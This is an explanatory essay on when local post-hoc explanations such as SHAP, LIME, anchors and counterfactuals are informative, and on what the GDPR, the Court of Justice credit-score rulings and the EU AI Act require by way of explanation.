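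The negative results do not apply to three kinds of explanation, because these describe a whole region. A *perfect anchor* has precision 1, so everyone who meets its condition gets the same decision. A *strong counterfactual* is the nearest point with a different decision, rather than just any such point (a *weak counterfactual*), so everyone closer gets the same decision as the applicant. A *locally stable* gradient is guaranteed to change only slowly within a stated distance.

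| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny wiggles | Linear functions; functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| Locally stable gradient | None proved | Differentiable functions with bounded gradients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; GAMs made of such trees | Decision trees of limited depth |
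| Anchor with precision below 1 | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | None proved | Decision trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Decision trees of limited depth; functions with a bounded rate of change, if the bank also gives the score at the new point |
| Strong counterfactual | None proved | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

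These results are from the September 2025 version. The paper is now titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which suits the results better. The old title was not literally true, because perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative even for very complex functions. These exceptions are hard to use in practice, because counterfactual software searches for a nearby point without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

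"Informative" is also a weak requirement, since any reduction in complexity satisfies it. Gradients determine a linear function completely, but by this definition they are still informative for functions whose gradients change a million times too fast to be useful to anyone. Günther and colleagues say the next step is to measure how much information an explanation transmits. Until someone does, the negative results are much stronger than the positive ones.

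The negative results hold even if the bank is honest, and they also apply in cooperative contexts, about which Bordt and colleagues had been optimistic in 2022. LIME's success with the newsgroup posts was still real, because the developer needs only a good hint. If she sees that "Posting" has a large weight, she can delete the word and run the classifier again. The theorems concern what she could conclude from the explanation alone.

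Image classifiers show why slowly changing gradients matter. The gradient of an image classifier is a picture that marks the pixels that most affect the score, and it often looks like noise. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay, von Luxburg and colleagues (2022) proposed that this picture is meaningful only if it points towards other realistic images. On a set of handwritten digits, the part that did so made up 0.31 of the gradient's length on average, against about 0.1 for random noise. Adversarial training, which makes a classifier resist small malicious changes to its input, raised this to 0.68. The paper also proves that a network can classify every test image correctly while almost half of its gradients point entirely away from realistic images. Pointing towards realistic images is necessary but not sufficient for a gradient to be meaningful,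 since a random realistic direction also looks structured but has nothing to do with the model. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) later explained the effect of adversarial training by proving that, for very small changes, a gradient points towards realistic images exactly to the extent that unrealistic changes to the image leave the model's output unaffected.

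### Useful facts that count as uninformative

In the loan example, the applicant learns that she would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income. If the bank's software just found some version of her application that the model approves, this is a weak counterfactual. It is true, and she can act on it, but under the definition it is uninformative for an arbitrary continuous function because it fixes the function at only one more point. A flexible function can pass through that point and still give any result for everyone else.

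Bordt and von Luxburg proved that, for a GAM, SHAP gives the exact contribution of each curve at the applicant's own values, and Günther and colleagues cite GAMs as the prime example of SHAP's success. But if the curves can jump arbitrarily, SHAP is uninformative for GAMs, because knowing exactly what her income contributed doesn't help the applicant work out what a slightly higher income would contribute.

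Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation should only be about one decision. They reply that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to judge an explanation algorithm formally by looking at each explanation in isolation. The algorithms probe the function at other points, so an explanation ought to restrict what the function can do there. They add that collecting more explanations does not help if each one is uninformative.

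This is a good reply to someone asking whether the bank treats people fairly, since that depends on the model's decisions on other applicants, but a poor one to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer vouches for simplicity or stability. A counterfactual that someone has checked against the model is tangible information about one application.

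Von Luxburg herself has used a different standard. In the applied-statistics paper, Bordt and colleagues ask whether an explanation has an *interpretation*, meaning a clear relationship to some question that people actually have. Feature attributions mostly fail this test. Counterfactuals pass, and so do anchors, because they express the idea that similar cases should have the same outcome. The two standards are independent. For example, a weak counterfactual has a clear meaning but may be uninformative, while SHAP on a shallow tree is informative although its meaning is disputed. An applicant can manage with an explanation that has a clear meaning, but an examiner who wants to draw conclusions about the model from explanations needs them to be informative as well.

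Bordt and colleagues apply the same test to *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network. Its methods also reduce something complicated, the network's internal activations, to a few numbers. Researchers in this field look for a summary that suits one particular network, whereas a post-hoc method applies the same summary to every function. They still have to say what concrete question their summary answers. Bordt and colleagues think some of this work does this well, for instance when a probe (a small model trained on the activations) tracks something people can recognise.

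Judging by the theorems, the bank could make its post-hoc explanations more informative by disclosing that its function is simple in a relevant sense, such as having gradients that change slowly, or by supplying explanations that hold for a whole region. In an adversarial context, though, the applicant has no reason to believe the bank. A single closer counterexample refutes a strong counterfactual, but confirming one means ruling out every closer point, which probably requires access to the model.

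## What the argument means for European law

A bank will not volunteer the access an examiner needs, so that access depends on what the law can require. Von Luxburg has worked on this question with Michèle Finck, a legal scholar at Tübingen who co-wrote the 2022 paper with her and two others. They also help lead the CZS Center for AI and Law, a Tübingen institute which is funded by the Carl Zeiss Foundation and supported the 2025 paper on informative explanations.

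### How the 2022 paper read the law

Two EU laws matter most for the refused applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone who processes personal data. The AI Act, still a draft in 2022, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose more risk.

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, a bank that makes automated decisions must tell people so when it obtains their data, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets them ask for the same information at any time, including after a refusal. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person consents. If the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human look at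 her case.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision. That phrase appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the GDPR but isn't binding by itself. Bordt and colleagues therefore called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI decision to be explainable. Europe's data protection authorities did not clarify the matter in their guidelines. They told companies to find "simple ways" of conveying the rationale, in enough detail for people to understand the reasons, but without necessarily disclosing the algorithm.

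The draft AI Act was no clearer. Its Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users to interpret the system's output", and a recital described this as a "certain degree" of transparency. For most other systems, the draft required at most telling people that they were dealing with AI. Bordt and colleagues thought this arguably did not amount to a duty to explain. They asked legislators to decide whether explanation was an end in itself or only one way of achieving transparency. If it was an end in itself and courts read the duty strictly, nobody could use a black box for a high-risk purpose. If it was only a means, other ways of achieving transparency might work better.

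In the draft, "users" meant the organisations that deploy a system, such as the bank, not the people it makes decisions about. Article 13 was therefore mainly about what a software developer owes the bank. The 2022 paper treats the developer and the bank as one party because their interests typically align, which makes their relationship cooperative by the paper's own definition. Its objection to post-hoc explanations applies much more strongly to a duty the bank owes the applicant, and the draft contained no such duty.

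### What courts and legislators have settled since

Bordt and colleagues expected that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what the GDPR requires. The court has now settled much of this in two cases about credit scores.

The earlier case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. Otherwise the agency could have said that the bank made the decision, while the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The law firm Arthur Cox writes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the ruling left open how much the agency has to disclose.

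The Court took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false and asked whether CK had a right to check it. It pointed out that without such a right, any company could simply provide incorrect information. Bordt and colleagues had warned about this situation, although the agency does not seem to have used an explanation algorithm.

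An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed what CK should receive, including the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". It drew on Recital 71 to reach this conclusion, although recitals are not binding. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have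 led to a different result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

There is therefore a right to an explanation, as the 2022 paper had thought possible, but only for automated decisions with serious effects. The final AI Act adds another. The Commission's original proposal did not include one, according to an opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc, but negotiators added it later. Under Article 86, in the European Commission's current version of the text, a person can demand from the organisation that took a decision a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which for this purpose excludes safety systems for critical infrastructure.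 The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If a computer refuses a loan without human involvement, the applicant can probably use the GDPR. Article 86 should help her more if a loan officer made the decision after looking at a score, since the GDPR's rules are for decisions based *solely* on automated processing. After the SCHUFA judgment, those rules also apply in some cases where a person decides using a score, but not in all of them.

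The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Freshfields, another law firm, confirms that credit scoring is among these uses. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 was also due to apply from August 2026, but it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties, so their postponement does not by itself settle when applicants can rely on it, and the GDPR is the safer route for now.

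### Whether a SHAP chart would be enough

Neither law mentions SHAP, LIME or any other explanation algorithm. A bank might still send the applicant a chart of her SHAP values and claim to have complied. The table compares what she is entitled to with what she would learn from the chart.

| Entitlement | What a SHAP chart of her score would add |
|---|---|
| The role of the AI system in the procedure (AI Act, Article 86) | Nothing. The chart looks the same whether the bank refuses all low scores automatically or an officer reviews each one. |
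| The main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | A number for each feature, but not the cut-off or the bank's reasons for using those features. |
| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR, Article 15) | How far each feature moved her score from an average, which depends on reference data the bank chose. |
| The ability to contest the decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Perhaps a lead, unless the bank's settings hide the feature that matters. |

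LIME would be even harder to defend in court, because its linear approximation is not the procedure the bank "actually applied".

Bordt and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that data protection law, including the GDPR, requires a company to justify its decision rule, not to explain the heuristics behind it. If the chart shows that the applicant's postcode lowered her score, she still doesn't know whether the bank was entitled to use it. To justify using it, the bank would have to give evidence that postcodes predict repayment and explain why using them does not amount to ethnic discrimination. An explanation algorithm can't provide this justification because it has access only to the model and the data.

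Counterfactual explanations have the strongest legal support so far of any kind of post-hoc explanation. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court suggested that the company could say how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

The Court's suggestion that something like an ordinary counterfactual may be sufficient is hard to reconcile with the verdict of Günther and colleagues, who wrote in September 2025 that they "find it hard to imagine" local post-hoc algorithms in their current form being appropriate under the AI Act. They singled out Article 86, saying that legislators surely had not wanted explanations from which nobody can deduce anything tangible. By their definition, an ordinary counterfactual is uninformative if the model is complex. But Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals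 anything about the model as a whole, while the Court asks whether one person can understand and contest one decision. The Court's standard seems closer to the wording of Article 86, which is about "the decision taken".

Even under the Court's standard, the bank can choose which changes to report. A judge or authority could remove much of this freedom by specifying the changes, for example by asking what would have happened with a different income, different debts and a different postcode. Because someone other than the bank would then choose the questions, this would be close to the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend.

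Günther and colleagues allow that explanation algorithms might still work if developers "enrich" their explanations with extra information, such as a guarantee that covers a whole region around the applicant. For example, the bank might state that it refuses everyone with her debts and an income within 2,000 euros of hers. A court could test this claim, unlike a SHAP value, because another customer's approved loan could refute it. They leave it to future research to determine whether enriched explanations can be made good enough for high-risk uses or whether regulators should give up on the approach.

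### What the authors want from lawmakers

The 2022 recommendations begin with the purposes of explanations. Bordt and colleagues found several in the legal texts and the documents behind them, including building trust, detecting malfunctions, and enabling people to challenge a decision. They want lawmakers to name the purpose of each duty to explain and then ask what would best achieve it. Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* shows why this is useful for credit scores. Someone with an unexpectedly low score may need different things from an explanation depending on whether she wants to change her behaviour or prepare a lawsuit.

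If the purpose is to prevent discrimination, the authors recommend that external examiners test the system directly. This is the only purpose for which they work out an alternative in any detail. The omnibus may make some of this testing easier. Comparing how a model treats ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendments allow wider use of such sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias.

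The authors argued that anyone who uses a black box has considerable discretion, which neither explanations nor regulation can completely remove. If society is "absolutely unwilling" to accept any discretion in some area, they concluded, the only solution is to forbid black boxes there and use inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They did not call for a general ban, and worried that excluding deep neural networks from all high-risk uses, including healthcare, might unduly hinder innovation. In their view, when a black box is acceptable depends on how well outsiders can examine it, and they thought research on this had barely begun.

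They also expected little from documentation alone. The draft Act already required much of it, but a developer makes so many choices about data, features and settings that manipulation is possible even if all the code is public. The authors feared that extensive documentation might only create "an appearance of objectivity".

Günther and colleagues list Panigutti and colleagues (2023) among those who have promoted post-hoc explanations for applications of the AI Act. That is a little misleading, because Panigutti and colleagues argued that the draft Act neither required explanation algorithms nor banned black boxes, and that it pursued its aims through documentation and human oversight instead. They and the Tübingen group therefore agree on much of what the draft said but differ on how much protection it would give.

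### Who would do the checking

Von Luxburg discussed these questions at a press briefing on 7 June 2023, a week before the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act. The German Science Media Center published the briefing as *Regulierung von KI*. Speaking as a computer scientist and not a lawyer, she called the effort to regulate AI important and approved of the Act's risk-based approach. Her main complaint was about enforcement. She said a company can document seven things it did to prevent bias, and asked who has the power to reply that this falls short of the state of the art, or that nobody can control bias in this application and the company should therefore not use AI for it.

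Von Luxburg raised the same problem about explanations. A bank can always tell her that she earns too little for a loan. The draft did not settle when anyone should believe this, who would check it, or whether the bank would have to stop using its system if the explanation proved inadequate. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since settled part of this, because an authority or court can now examine what a company would prefer to keep secret. The ruling does not settle what happens to a model that nobody can explain adequately.

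At the briefing, she said more bluntly than in her papers that there will be no way to meaningfully explain black-box methods such as deep networks, whether the whole model or its individual decisions. She also said that neither state inspection nor publishing all the code will make them transparent. The theorems her group has since proved are slightly weaker, because they allow for exceptions such as strong counterfactuals.

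Asked whether the Act would stifle innovation, she said that this was not really her field, but that she expected no effect at all because the draft required little more than documentation. She also saw no threat to research. On language models, she said that developers can take precautions but cannot rule out unwanted output in advance. In her view, society has to decide whether to let companies build such systems for profit, and if it does, it has to accept that they are partly uncontrollable. She thought that a person who misuses a system, for example by producing fake news to influence an election, is responsible for that misuse.

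Von Luxburg most wanted changes that lay outside the AI Act. She could not name a German institution with the expertise and staff to inspect AI systems, and suggested that the country might need a new federal agency. She also wanted a debate about whether large companies should control language models, and how the public could keep access to them. The Act did require member states to designate authorities by August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Article 58 of the GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need from a company. But these legal powers address only part of her concern, because an authority that can obtain a bank's model still needs people who know how to test it.

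Sandra Wachter, one of the inventors of counterfactual explanations, was on the same panel and had a related worry. Under the draft, most developers of high-risk systems would certify their own compliance, using technical standards written largely by people from industry. She thought the standards might list explanation tools without specifying when to use each. She wanted individuals to have enforceable rights as a counterweight, and hoped the ones Parliament had proposed would survive the negotiations. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for Article 86, and in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) it now insists that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

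Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has warned the people who write the standards about explanation methods. In January 2025 it published a white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, partly to alert experts on the committees working out how to implement the AI Act. Much like Bordt and colleagues, the agency considers explanation methods beneficial for research and for improving models in industry, but questions whether anyone can rely on them to assess AI products or protect consumers. According to a summary by the industry network Silicon Saxony, its reasons include that the methods disagree with one another and are easy to manipulate.

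*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) reported similar views from interviews with 15 experts in AI, explanation methods and certification. It found that the methods can help developers by exposing biases and failures, but will probably contribute little to certification, which requires complete and correct information about a system.
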